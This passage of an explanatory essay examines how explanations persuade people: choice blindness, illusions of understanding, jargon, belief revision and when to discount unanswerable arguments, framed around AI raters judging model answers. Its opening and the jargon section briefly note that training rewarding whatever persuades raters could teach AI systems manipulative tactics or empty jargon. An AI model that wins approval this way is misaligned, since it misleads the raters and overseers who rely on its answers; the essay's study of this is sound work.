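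A focus on conduct also makes it unclear how to treat AI systems, which may have no intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries variations of a digital platform and keeps those that increase some behaviour, such as buying a product. It could arrive at tactics that people would call manipulative if a human used them, although nobody planned them. One response, from the philosopher Michael Klenk, is to define manipulation as influence used without concern for whether it reveals reasons to its target. Training that rewards whatever persuades raters could fit this definition.

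### The same reasoning with different results

Careful attention to an honest speaker's argument can lead to a right or a wrong answer. Suppose a quiz contestant believes that neither 2,047 nor 8,191 is prime. A friend points out that both numbers are 1 less than 2 raised to a prime exponent. The exponents 2, 3, 5 and 7 give 3, 7, 31 and 127, which are all prime. The contestant confirms these four results and concludes that 2,047 and 8,191, with exponents 11 and 13, must be prime as well. In fact 8,191 is prime, but 2,047 is 23 × 89.

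The contestant followed the same process both times. One revision is a misleading change and the other is a corrective change, but neither is a correction, because the rule is false and four examples do not establish it. An observer who asked only whether the contestant had weighed the argument rather than deferred to the friend would have approved of both revisions.

A defender of the process proposal could reply that only good reasoning should count. The observer would then have to find the flaw in the argument, which may be as hard as answering the question. Good reasoning also doesn't guarantee a true conclusion, since Bob could reason faultlessly from what Anna told him and still be misled by what she left out.

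How people reached a revised judgment can still be useful evidence if revisions have a higher likelihood ratio among people who weighed the argument than among those who relied on cues. The Missouri experiment could not show whether this is so, because it measured opinions about a policy and had no correct answer to compare them with.

### People's reports of what moved them

To use process as evidence, a developer also needs to know which process took place. The developer can ask the rater, but psychologists have long doubted such answers. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recalls an experiment in which Nisbett and Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and people instead described differences they thought they saw between the stockings.

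In choice blindness experiments, researchers secretly swap a person's choice for a different one and ask the person to explain the new one. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg did this with moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012). They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with twelve statements on a scale from 1 to 9. Some participants rated general principles, and others rated current issues, such as whether governments should forbid large-scale surveillance of e-mail.

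The questionnaire was on a clipboard, with a lightly glued slip of paper covering part of the first page. When participants folded that page over the back, the slip stuck to the clipboard and exposed a new set of statements, some with the opposite meaning. Someone who had strongly agreed that governments should forbid surveillance now appeared to have strongly agreed that they should permit it. The researchers then asked each participant to read aloud and explain three answers, two of them reversed in this way.

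Participants detected 47% of the reversals, either objecting immediately or reporting a suspicion afterwards. Those who objected at the time usually thought they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. But 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once, as judged unanimously by three people who read the transcripts without knowing the original answers. Participants missed nearly a third of the reversals even when they had chosen 1 or 9, the ends of the scale.

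The arguments fitted the altered answers well. The readers' estimates of where participants stood correlated at 0.71 with the altered ratings, compared with 0.59 for unaltered answers. A close fit between a person's reasons and their apparent position therefore did not show that they had originally held it.

Wu found a similar result with people comparing AI-written answers. Fifty online participants chose the better of two answers and then justified their choice on a page that showed only one. Four times per participant, the page showed the answer they had rejected, and in 91% of these 200 cases they did not detect the swap. On the question of why people call Lucifer the "morning star", a participant chose one answer but then praised the other for saying that the morning star was the brightest object after the moon and the sun, which the chosen answer did not mention.

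When a rater switches to B after reading an explanation and gives a sensible reason, that is weak evidence that the reason caused the switch. A rater who switched because the explanation was long, or because it gave them a feeling of understanding, might still cite its best argument when asked, since the explanation has already put that argument into words.

However, some people in these experiments may have noticed the swap and kept quiet. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), 41 people chose between photographs, and the researchers swapped 328 of their choices. Participants objected to 56% of the swaps at the time, but later identified 84% of them from a sheet showing all the pairs. Pupils widen with surprise, and participants' pupils widened on average even when they saw a swapped photograph and did not object. Nine of the ten participants who never objected said they had thought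 the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) also found that people reported mismatches more often when the experimenter seemed less reliable.

Reluctance to speak up is probably not the whole explanation, since Vogel's doctoral thesis found that people can miss false feedback even when told to look for it. Such reluctance also would not make stated reasons more trustworthy, because people may give reasons for a choice they know they did not make if the situation seems to call for it. Of the ten participants who never objected in the photograph experiment, eight said they had given reasons for choosing the pictures in front of them.

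Choice blindness experiments are weaker evidence about how people explain their real choices, because experimenters mislead participants about what they chose. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) studied people who had not been misled. Participants made 100 choices between homes that differed in nine ways, such as size and nearby traffic, and then reported how much weight they had given each feature. The average correlation between these reports and the weights calculated from their choices was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another, far above the 0.44 that a sample of decision scientists predicted. For choices between films, it was 0.57. Observers who saw all of another person's choices, and were paid more for accurate estimates, estimated the weights less accurately than the person who had made the choices. This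 suggests that people know something about their own decisions that they could not have inferred from their behaviour.

Individual accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, though, and the task made reporting relatively easy. The researchers told participants to pay attention to how they made their choices, and later gave them a list of the features that had varied. A rater who explains a switch usually has no such list. If the explanation's fluency caused the switch, the rater may never consider it.

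A reason may also justify the new judgment without having caused the change. Suppose a rater switches from A to B because B's explanation is longer, and only later notices that A contradicts itself. The rater now has a good reason to prefer B, and a developer can check the contradiction without knowing what caused the switch. The cause matters more when the developer treats the switch itself as evidence that B is better.

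Experiments can identify causes without relying on people's reports. Petty and colleagues learned that expertise mattered by changing the supposed source of the recording while keeping the arguments the same. A developer could similarly give some raters an explanation and others a version of the same length and style with a serious flaw in its main argument. If both groups switched to B equally often, the flaw would have made no difference to the overall rate. Individual raters could still have switched for different reasons, and the comparison would not show which of them had noticed the flaw.

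## How an explanation can feel like understanding without giving it

A rater who reads only the claim "B is better" must rely on the AI system's word. An explanation adds reasons the rater can check and an account of how the facts fit together, which the rater can use again. Someone who hears only that a bridge has closed knows one fact. If they also hear that the river is washing away the bed beneath one of the piers, they can predict that the bridge will still be closed next week, and may wonder whether the next bridge downstream is at risk too.

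The psychologist Tania Lombrozo, in *Learning By Thinking* (2017), argues that people put so much effort into explaining past events because doing so helps them predict and influence future ones. In one of her experiments, some young children explained why events in a story had happened, while others answered yes-or-no questions about the same events. The children who explained were much more likely to work out the story's moral, such as the value of patience, although nobody told them whether their explanations were right.

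An explanation usually leaves people feeling that things make sense. That feeling can arise even when the reasons are bad or missing, and it may be what persuades the rater.

### Clarity as a signal to stop thinking

In *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that the feeling of understanding, or "clarity", makes people easy to mislead. Nobody has time to fully investigate every question that affects them, so people need a quick way to decide when they have thought enough. Nguyen supposes that they often rely on clarity, continuing to think while something seems confusing and moving on once it seems clear.

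The feeling of understanding is a useful signal because it tends to accompany real understanding. Nguyen's later *Hostile Epistemology* compares it to the burn people feel during exercise, a rough but workable sign of a good workout. Related evidence concerns fluency, which is how easily someone can process information. People are more likely to accept statements that are familiar or printed in a legible typeface. Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach, whose analysis Nguyen cites, calculated that treating fluency as a sign of truth is a good rule of thumb as long as people encounter more true statements than false ones.

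The feeling of understanding saves effort because it lets a person skip the thorough investigation they would need to be sure they fully understood something. The feeling can therefore occur without understanding, and someone else can produce it without helping the person understand.

Someone who imitates a good explanation has two advantages over an honest explainer. The imitation only has to hold up until the audience stops asking questions. The imitator can also change anything that makes the account less clear, because it doesn't have to fit the facts.

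Nguyen describes real understanding to identify which of its features can be imitated. People who understand a subject see how its facts connect. They have a model of it, which they can use to predict, investigate further and classify new cases, and they can produce and communicate new explanations. Philosophers disagree about whether these abilities are part of understanding or only result from it, but either way they are signs of it. These abilities also come with pleasant sensations, as facts fall into place and explanations come easily.

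Conspiracy theories can give people a strong feeling of understanding. Nguyen quotes a believer in a flat Earth who said that life and the universe had become "more manageable". Nguyen's other main example, which involves no deceiver, comes from a university where Nguyen once worked. Staff scored each class against official learning outcomes, and a database fed those scores into the department's outcomes and eventually into the university's core values. Entering students' test results gave Nguyen a sense of seeing exactly how a class served the university's mission, although a multiple-choice test is weak evidence of something like moral reflection.

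The philosopher Linda Zagzebski thinks people always know when they understand something, so she denies that the feeling of understanding and understanding itself can occur separately. Experiments on how people rate their own understanding make that hard to accept. A more serious objection is that Nguyen does not directly test whether clarity makes people stop inquiring. Nguyen defends this supposition by arguing that it would explain several observations about conspiracy theories, official statistics and fluency, but other causes could explain them too. For example, people may stick with a conspiracy theory because it flatters them or because their friends believe it, and they might then stop inquiring even if the theory confused them. Nguyen accepts that the argument makes the supposition only plausible and that it needs more empirical work. Even if the supposition is wrong, people can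 feel that they understand something when they don't, so the feeling is not proof that they do.

Philosophers also disagree about how to treat the feeling of understanding. J. D. Trout thinks scientists should largely ignore it and judge explanations by how well they predict. Nguyen replies that people making everyday decisions rarely have time for this, and suggests that they learn to distrust ideas that are effortless and pleasant and seem to explain everything. This distrust would also make people reject some true explanations. It would raise the likelihood ratio of their revisions only if misleading explanations tend to be clearer than sound ones, as Nguyen expects when imitators can ignore the facts.

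### Overrating one's own understanding

The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found in 2002 that people overrate how well they understand everyday devices, an error known as the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zips and can openers. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, tried to answer a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. They rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the items than before.

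People overestimated their understanding of devices more than their knowledge of facts such as national capitals, the plots of films, or procedures such as cooking pasta. So general overconfidence is unlikely to be the whole cause. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts work. For example, someone can fasten a zip every morning without needing to know how the slider joins the teeth.

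A lower rating does not always mean a person has found a particular gap. Meyers (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, reports that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion, so trying to explain something may make people more modest about their knowledge in general. This modesty can affect whom they believe. *Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert economist opinion* describes experiments on economic questions in which people who had just found that they knew less than they thought, even about something irrelevant, revised their opinions more in response to expert economists than to the general public.

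People can even feel they understand something better without reading an explanation of it. In experiments reported by Brown University (2016), people felt they understood a phenomenon better when the researchers told them scientists understood it. The effect persisted in a test with 257 volunteers in which the researchers shortened the descriptions and reminded readers that a description is not an explanation.

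### Jargon and irrelevant detail

Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, ran nine experiments with 6,698 people. Many of the explanations were circular, meaning that they only restated what they were supposed to explain. One was that scented candles cause bladder cancer because burning them changes how bladder cells replicate, which leads to bladder cancer. A second version added that the change was in "base excision repair", and a third replaced some of the ordinary words with this phrase.

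Other experiments used either minimal explanations, which gave part of a mechanism, or complete ones, which gave each main step. The table shows how satisfying people found each kind on a scale from 1 to 7. The ratings were calculated from the published estimates, and a different group of more than 700 people rated each kind.

| Explanation | No jargon | Jargon added | Jargon in place of ordinary words |
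|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | 2.8 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Minimal | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Complete | 4.4 | 4.3 | 4.0 |

Adding jargon made only the circular explanations more satisfying. People still preferred the complete ones, but by about 0.8 points instead of 1.6, so satisfaction became a weaker sign of a good explanation. A further experiment found the same pattern. Jargon did not make the circular explanations easier to follow, and using it in place of ordinary words made them harder to follow.

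Cruz and Lombrozo propose that readers notice the gap in a circular explanation but assume that an unfamiliar term fills it. When they asked people how many gaps an explanation had, people saw fewer in circular explanations that contained jargon. The effect persisted when the researchers made up the terms, such as "dryholysis" in place of "hydrolysis", so readers can't have been relying on knowledge of the words' meanings. Jargon also made the source seem more expert, but that can't account for the whole effect, because it did the same for complete explanations without making them more satisfying.

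Two simple exercises reduced the effect of jargon on how satisfying people found circular explanations. In one experiment, people rated an explanation, tried to answer a follow-up question that required a step missing from the explanation, and rated it again. The published estimates imply that jargon made circular explanations about 0.95 points more satisfying before the question and 0.55 points afterwards. In another experiment, people wrote their own explanations, and the effect fell from about 1.1 points to 0.5. Each exercise removed roughly half of the effect, so people still found circular explanations more satisfying with jargon than without it.

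The extra satisfaction may be rational. A reader may take the jargon as a sign that experts know the missing step, and in several of the experiments jargon made people more inclined to consult an expert before deciding. But high ratings for the explanation still reward the jargon, and Cruz and Lombrozo warn that language models could learn to include it as a result.

Irrelevant neuroscience can have a similar effect. In experiments that Deena Weisberg and colleagues published in 2008, people read good or circular explanations of psychological findings, some with a neuroscience detail that added nothing to the reasoning. The first experiment included 81 novices, according to *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*. Yale Alumni Magazine's *If it sounds like neuroscience it must be true* reports that people without training could tell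 good explanations from bad ones, but were much worse at it when the explanations included neuroscience. The neuroscience made bad explanations far more believable and good ones only slightly more so. People with advanced training in cognitive science were not affected.

Later results are mixed. Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, note that attempts to replicate the persuasive effects of neuroscientific explanations and brain images had largely failed. In their own two experiments, people found neuroscience persuasive when it supported what they already believed, and rated the same study poorly when it did not. But in four experiments with 385 students, Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) found that irrelevant neuroscience text improved ratings of both good and circular explanations, while brain images added nothing. Weisberg,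 Taylor and Hopkins, in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, list several other studies that found an effect of the text. There is therefore better evidence that neuroscience text persuades people than that brain images do, although the size of the effect probably depends on whether readers already agree with the conclusion.

People tend to prefer explanations that contain neuroscience or jargon. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* notes that they also tend to prefer explanations that are longer, include more causes, or give the phenomenon an empty label.

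### Explaining a possibility makes it seem more likely

Trying to explain how a zip works can reveal gaps in a person's knowledge, but people who succeed in explaining why something might happen tend to become more confident that it will. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes a 1977 experiment in which Lee Ross and colleagues gave participants detailed case histories of psychiatric patients. Participants explained in writing why a patient might later have done something specific, such as committing suicide or contributing to the Peace Corps, a US volunteer programme. Although they knew the event was hypothetical, those who had explained it thought it more likely than those who had not.

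Koehler's *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) reviews such experiments and proposes a cause. To explain a possibility, people temporarily assume it is true and ask how well it could account for the evidence. While they assume it, they interpret the evidence in its favour, search for more evidence that fits, and neglect the alternatives. For instance, a patient's restlessness might look like despair to someone explaining a suicide, but like energy to someone explaining volunteer work. Afterwards, people fail to allow for this one-sided search. Other psychologists give a simpler account, in which explaining an outcome makes the arguments for it easier to recall.

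On Koehler's account, any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true should raise their confidence in it, so reading a case for answer B might work much like writing one. Yet explaining reduces overconfidence in some experiments and increases confidence in others. Brockbank and Walker (2022), in *Explanation impacts hypothesis generation, but not evaluation, during learning*, suggest a way to reconcile these results. If explaining helps people come up with hypotheses but not evaluate them, it will help them notice when they have no explanation, but not when the explanation they have is false.

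People can even keep a belief after the evidence they explained is discredited. In the first experiment in *Perseverance of Social Theories* (Anderson, Lepper and Ross, 1980), Stanford students read about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter. For half of them, the cases suggested that risk-takers make better firefighters, and for the other half, worse ones. The students explained the pattern in writing, and the researchers then told 40 of them that the evidence was fictitious and that they had been assigned a pattern at random.

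These 40 students then predicted how firefighters would respond to five new dilemmas. Those who had explained why risk-takers do better expected good firefighters to choose the risky option 32 percentage points more often than bad ones. Those who had explained the opposite expected good firefighters to choose it 5.5 points less often. Ten students who had seen neither pattern expected good firefighters to choose it 19 points more often. The two groups had moved in opposite directions, so at most one can have moved closer to the truth. Every student who saw the cases in this experiment had to explain them, so the effect of explaining could not be separated from the effect of seeing the cases. A second experiment, in which only some students had to explain the cases, suggested that explaining was partly responsible.

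### Considering the opposite

People can counteract this effect by working out how a different outcome could be true. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) tested this with 150 participants across two settings where people often favour what they already believe: judging new evidence on social issues and testing impressions of someone's personality. They told some participants to consider the opposite, or gave them materials that made the opposite possibility more obvious, and told others to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Considering the opposite reduced bias more than trying to be fair. One plausible reason is that people who judge one-sidedly already think they are being fair, so telling them to be fair gives them nothing new to do.

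In three experiments, Hirt and Markman found that explaining any plausible alternative, not only the exact opposite, could reduce bias, because it led people to think of further possibilities for themselves. The method can also help experts. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer studied anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen, and found that experts who listed arguments against the number were less affected by it.

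A rater who has read the case for B could write the best case for A before deciding. This would make the comparison less one-sided, but it would not guarantee a better answer. If B is better, a rater who writes a clever case for A might go back to wrongly preferring A.

### Testing whether someone has understood

When someone changes their mind after reading an explanation, these experiments suggest testing whether, without looking at the text, they can reproduce the reasoning, apply it to a new case, and say what would count against it.

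Someone who has read the circular explanation about candles can repeat that burning them changes base excision repair, but can't say how the smoke affects the bladder. An answer can sound good without containing that missing step, so the examiner has to ask about it. Cruz and Lombrozo asked 421 new participants to rate explanations that people in an earlier experiment had written. On a seven-point scale, explanations that kept jargon from the original scored 0.9 points higher than those written after reading a jargon-free version. But only about a fifth of the explanations written after reading jargon contained any. The rest scored 0.1 points higher than those based on jargon-free versions, a difference that could be due to chance.

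Testing a person on a new case can show whether they understood an explanation or only remember its wording. Suppose the explanation for choosing B is that program A is unsafe because it pastes whatever a user types straight into a database command. A rater who understands this should be able to find the same flaw in a program that looks quite different.

Asking what would count against an explanation is especially useful with conspiracy theories. Believers can often state the theory fluently and apply it to almost any event. But some theories predict that journalists and scientists will attack them, so believers take each attack as confirmation and may be unable to name any evidence that would change their minds. In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, Heck (2026) similarly argues that because every explanation is incomplete, scientists should treat theirs as provisional and use tools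 such as preregistration, which means recording plans and predictions before collecting data.

Passing the test shows that a person has grasped an argument, but not that the argument is sound. The quiz contestant came to believe that 2 raised to any prime exponent, minus 1, is prime. The contestant could state this false rule, apply it to new exponents and explain that a single factor of 2,047 would refute it. Knowing this helps only if the contestant checks for a factor, and dividing 2,047 by each prime in turn would reveal 23 on the ninth attempt. The Stanford students could also explain a pattern and apply it to new cases, although the researchers had invented the evidence for it.

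The test also can't detect what an explanation leaves out. Bob could reproduce and apply everything Anna told him about abortion, and name evidence that would change his mind, without learning that she had withheld some evidence. And passing the test doesn't prove that Anna's reasons caused Bob to revise his judgment.

The new judgment may be right even if the person fails the test, since they may have good reason to trust whoever wrote the explanation. The experiments on jargon and explanatory depth measured how satisfied or knowledgeable people felt, not how often they gave up right and wrong answers, so the experiments can't show whether revisions by people who pass the test have a higher likelihood ratio.

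## When to doubt an argument one cannot answer

Suppose a listener is confident in a judgment, hears an argument against it, follows every step and can't find a mistake. They may feel obliged to give up the judgment, or they may suspect a mistake they can't see. Many people can't say where Zeno's arguments that nothing moves go wrong, but they still believe that things move, and few would call them unreasonable. It is less clear whether this response is reasonable on a question where informed people disagree.

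### What formal theories of belief revision require

The standard formal theory of how to change a set of beliefs is called AGM, after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences, together with everything that follows logically from them. A shortened version of an example from Gärdenfors (1992), in *Belief Revision*, shows the main difficulty. Someone believes three things:

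1. All European swans are white.
2. The bird in the trap is a swan.
3. The bird in the trap comes from Europe.

They then learn that the bird is black. At least one of the three beliefs must be false. Some European swans may be black, the bird may not be a swan, or somebody may have brought it from Australia. Giving up any one of the three beliefs would restore consistency, so logic alone does not determine which was wrong. In AGM, people keep as many of their beliefs as they can and give up the least "entrenched" ones, meaning those least useful for explaining things and guiding inquiry.

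The theory leaves no room to doubt that the bird is black. Under a rule called Success, a person always accepts the new statement, and the only question is what to give up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) calls this the most controversial of the theory's basic rules for revision, because a person may reasonably find some statements too implausible to accept. Later variants drop it:

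- In **screened revision**, a person has core beliefs and rejects any statement that conflicts with them.
- In **credibility-limited revision**, a person accepts only statements from a set they consider credible.
- In **semi-revision**, a person accepts a conflicting statement only if it has more value for inquiry than the beliefs it contradicts.
- In **selective revision**, a person can accept part of a statement and reject the rest.

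Logicians are still developing these variants. *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (2026) defines a version in which a person ignores any statement that would destabilise their beliefs.

If an argument's premises rule out a listener's judgment, the listener can give up the judgment or doubt that the premises are all true, even without knowing which one is false. The philosopher G. E. Moore answered sceptics about the external world this way. He was more certain that he had a hand than that all of their premises were true.

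The variants allow a listener to refuse a conclusion, but they include no test for when refusing is wise. They take the core beliefs or the credible statements as given, and they are designed to keep beliefs consistent, not to make them true. Someone whose core beliefs included a flat Earth could follow every rule of screened revision and still believe the Earth is flat.

### Evidence about one's own reasoning

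Higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how reliable one's own reasoning is rather than about the question itself, can be a reason to refuse an argument one cannot answer. Christensen (2010) notes in *Higher-Order Evidence* that ordinary new evidence, such as an updated weather forecast, by contrast doesn't suggest that a person reasoned badly before.

In Christensen's main example, a person solves a simple logic puzzle and then learns that they have taken a drug that makes 80% of people get such puzzles wrong almost every time. The drug has not in fact affected this person, and their answer follows logically from the facts of the puzzle. Christensen argues that they should still become much less confident, because they can't tell whether they are among the unaffected 20%. Some philosophers object that a correct deduction should count for more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's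 *Higher-Order Evidence* considers whether such cases involve two incompatible norms. In its example, a woman has reason to suspect that a lack of oxygen has impaired her thinking, and one norm might require her to believe her conclusion while the other requires her to suspend judgment.

A skilled advocate can make a listener feel convinced of a claim whether or not it is true. If the listener knows that clever advocates could have convinced them of the opposite, their feeling of being convinced is a poor guide on this question, and they have reason to discount it. They may have this reason even if the argument they heard is sound.

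### Two defences of standing firm

The blogger Scott Alexander defended a policy of this kind in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), later reposting the essay on Slate Star Codex. When he was young, Alexander read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, which proposes a radically different ancient history, and found it obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals obviously correct, and then the rebuttals of the rebuttals. His reasoning can be set out as follows:

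1. On some subjects, a listener finds false arguments as convincing as true ones.
2. If so, being convinced by an argument on one of those subjects is no evidence that its conclusion is true.
3. A listener who has received no evidence should keep the belief they had before.
4. Therefore, on those subjects, a listener should not change their mind when an argument convinces them.

The second premise is Bayes' rule applied to a likelihood ratio of 1. The first is a claim about a particular listener, and Alexander tested it, without knowing any ancient history, by reading other unorthodox authors. They traced the story of Noah's Flood to the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation or a meteor strike. At most one of these theories could be true, but all four seemed practically proven to him, so he had found at least three false theories convincing.

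The third premise needs more care, because Alexander's belief depended on which book he had read last. He eventually accepted the view of professional archaeologists, so he was trusting their reliability and not only his earlier beliefs. He trusts his own reasoning on most questions and applies the policy only to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, but he thinks most people should apply it much more widely.

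The philosopher Jeremy Fantl defends a related view in *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018). He calls an argument "apparently flawless" if a person has spent time on it, finds each step compelling and can't identify a flaw. His central argument concerns controversial claims on which a person has no special training:

1. If an untrained person knows that a controversial claim is true, there could easily be an apparently flawless argument against it.
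2. If there could easily be such an argument, then meeting one will sometimes make no difference to whether the person knows the claim.
3. Untrained people do know some controversial claims, and by a comfortable margin.
4. Therefore, an untrained person can sometimes still know a controversial claim after meeting an apparently flawless argument against it.

The first premise rests on modesty about one's own abilities, because clever people want to argue against any controversial claim and often use methods an untrained person can't assess. The second holds because evidence a person already expected should change their mind very little. Fantl supports the third with examples. People can know, for instance, that vaccines don't cause autism without having read everything opponents of vaccination have written.

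Fantl also faces the problem that if listeners should distrust their reaction to the other side's argument, perhaps they should equally distrust the argument for their own view. He answers that people judge some kinds of evidence better than others. A murderer who learns that a stranger's fingerprints are on the weapon may be unable to explain them, but still knows from memory who committed the crime. Similarly, someone whose judgment rests on evidence they can assess well may keep that judgment against a statistical argument they can't assess. Listeners can't use this defence if both sides rest on statistics they can't assess.

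Training can therefore make a belief harder to keep. An expert who finds no flaw in an opposing argument has learned more than a novice who finds none, because the expert would probably have noticed one. So Fantl thinks academic authors should present the opposing case fully. This teaches readers to evaluate the authors' own argument, which makes that argument harder for them to dismiss.

### Whether standing firm protects errors

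Both policies can protect false beliefs as well as true ones. Fantl claims only that knowledge can survive an argument one cannot answer, and nobody can know something false. But a person who wrongly believes that vaccines cause autism will usually think they know it. They can also dismiss statistics they cannot fault by saying that clever opponents were bound to produce them.

Alexander accepts that his policy has this drawback. He thinks people who take every convincing argument seriously are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but are also the only people who can discover that something everybody believes is wrong and persuade others to consider it. In his view, most people refuse beliefs that sound "weird", and what sounds weird depends on their upbringing. The claim that astrology doesn't work may sound weird to someone raised among people who believe in it.

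Rules for spotting bad arguments in advance have the same weakness. One such rule, which Fantl discusses, is to distrust new arguments that resemble discredited old ones. The legal scholar Josephine Ross, for example, compared appeals to children's welfare in arguments against same-sex marriage with similar appeals once made against interracial marriage. Fantl finds this comparison convincing, but notes that opponents of abortion similarly compare arguments for abortion rights with arguments that once defended slavery. Many people who accept one of these comparisons reject the other.

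Critics may also object that Fantl's view permits dogmatism, citing a puzzle usually credited to the philosopher Saul Kripke. If someone knows that Tom stole a book, they know that any evidence of his innocence is misleading, so it seems they may decide in advance to ignore it. Gilbert Harman replied that new evidence can destroy the knowledge. Once a witness gives Tom an alibi, the person may no longer know that Tom is guilty, and so may no longer know that the alibi is misleading. Fantl considers his view compatible with this reply because his claim concerns arguments that a person should have expected. Another clever essay on a much-debated question often won't destroy knowledge, even though an unexpected alibi can.

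Much then depends on how often untrained people know controversial claims to be true. Nathan Ballantyne describes someone who formed a careful opinion on an economic question fifteen years ago and now finds hundreds of articles and books that may bear on it, none of which they have read. Ballantyne argues that it is often irrational to keep such an opinion, while Fantl thinks it is rational more often. *Let Me Think About It More* (Ballantyne, 2024) also questions whether being an amateur makes it easier to keep knowledge while dismissing an argument. A review of *The Limitations of the Open Mind* in *The Philosophical Quarterly* notes that controversial knowledge is rather easy to acquire on Fantl's view. If such knowledge is rare, Fantl's conclusion is true but applies to few people.

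A listener who does find a flaw should not be too reassured either. Fantl notes that people look for mistakes in ways that protect what they already believe, so they may "find" flaws even in sound arguments. If a listener would have found fault with the argument whether or not it was sound, finding fault is only weak evidence that it is unsound.

### When discounting is justified

How much a listener should discount an argument depends on how easily a misleading argument could have looked flawless to them, and on why the advocate took that side. Suppose a listener is right about 90% of two-option questions of a certain kind. On one of these questions, they hear an argument against their answer and find no flaw in it. Arguments for true answers look flawless to them 95% of the time. The table shows how confident they should remain in their original answer for different assumed rates at which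 misleading arguments look flawless to them.

| Listener and advocate | Misleading arguments that look flawless | Confidence if the advocate had to oppose the listener | Confidence if the advocate chose the side they believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled listener, ordinary advocate | 10% | 49% | 19% |
| Skilled listener, skilled advocate | 50% | 83% | 54% |
| Unskilled listener, ordinary advocate | 60% | 85% | 59% |
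| Unskilled listener, skilled advocate | 85% | 89% | 67% |

The last column applies if the advocate first judged the question independently and such judgments are right 80% of the time. The advocate's disagreement is then evidence in itself. When a skilled advocate faces an unskilled listener, the advocate's choice of side provides nearly all the listener's evidence, because the listener learns almost nothing from the argument. This supports Alexander's decision to rely on archaeologists instead of judging their arguments for himself.

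An advocate's freedom to choose a side helps the listener only if the advocate uses it to follow the evidence. Ballantyne imagines a cigarette manufacturer, Big Smoke, that pays researchers who then conclude that smoking is harmless. If the company would have paid for that conclusion whatever the facts were, its choice of side is no more informative than an assigned one. Freedom to choose the question as well can make matters worse, because an advocate who wants to win may look for a false conclusion that has an unusually good argument. A misleading argument is then more likely to look flawless.

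The 90% in this example is how often the listener has been right on similar questions, which may differ from how sure they feel. Someone who feels 90% sure but is right only 60% of the time has much less reason to stand firm. In the third row, for instance, their confidence should fall to 49% if the advocate was required to argue against them.

Discounting an argument also differs from ignoring it. Alexander writes that he would refuse to admit any possibility that an unorthodox historian was right. That goes too far unless false arguments convince him exactly as often as true ones. Suppose ordinary advocates are assigned to argue against an unskilled listener's answer. After one argument the listener cannot fault, they should still be 85% confident in that answer, but after five independent ones they should be only 47% confident. In practice, arguments for the same conclusion are rarely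 independent. They often share a premise or exploit the same gap in the listener's knowledge, and five that do may justify little more doubt than one.

### Background assumptions and 3,051 online debates

Two people can agree on a question, hear the same message and end up disagreeing. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs separately, whereas Bob expects Smith to vote with her party. When they learn that the party will not support the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob now expects her not to.

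Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026), in *Change My View*, study persuasion with a probabilistic model of such background assumptions. In the model, evidence affects a claim only through an assumption such as "the source is reliable". The disagreement between two people who have seen the same evidence is then

disagreement about the claim = leverage × disagreement about the assumption

where leverage is how much more probable the claim is if the assumption is true than if it is false. Suppose a claim is 90% probable if its source is reliable and 30% probable if not, a leverage of 60 points. A listener who is 80% sure that the source is reliable should give the claim a probability of 78%. One who is only 30% sure should give it 48%. If a speaker wins over the doubter, so that they become 70% sure, the doubter's figure for the claim rises to 72% and the disagreement shrinks from 30 points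 to 6.

The researchers conclude that persuaders should first seek agreement on background assumptions, for example by conceding a point. They also state that bringing two people's initial views of an assumption closer together guarantees less disagreement after they see the evidence, which is true if one person moves towards the other, but not in general. Suppose the evidence is nine times as likely if the assumption is true. Initial probabilities of 90% and 50% then become 99% and 90%, whereas 50% and 20%, which are closer together, become 90% and 69%.

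More importantly, the model describes agreement, not accuracy. If the source in the example is unreliable, the claim is only 30% probable. In that case, winning the doubter's trust made their judgment worse by moving their estimate from 48% to 72%.

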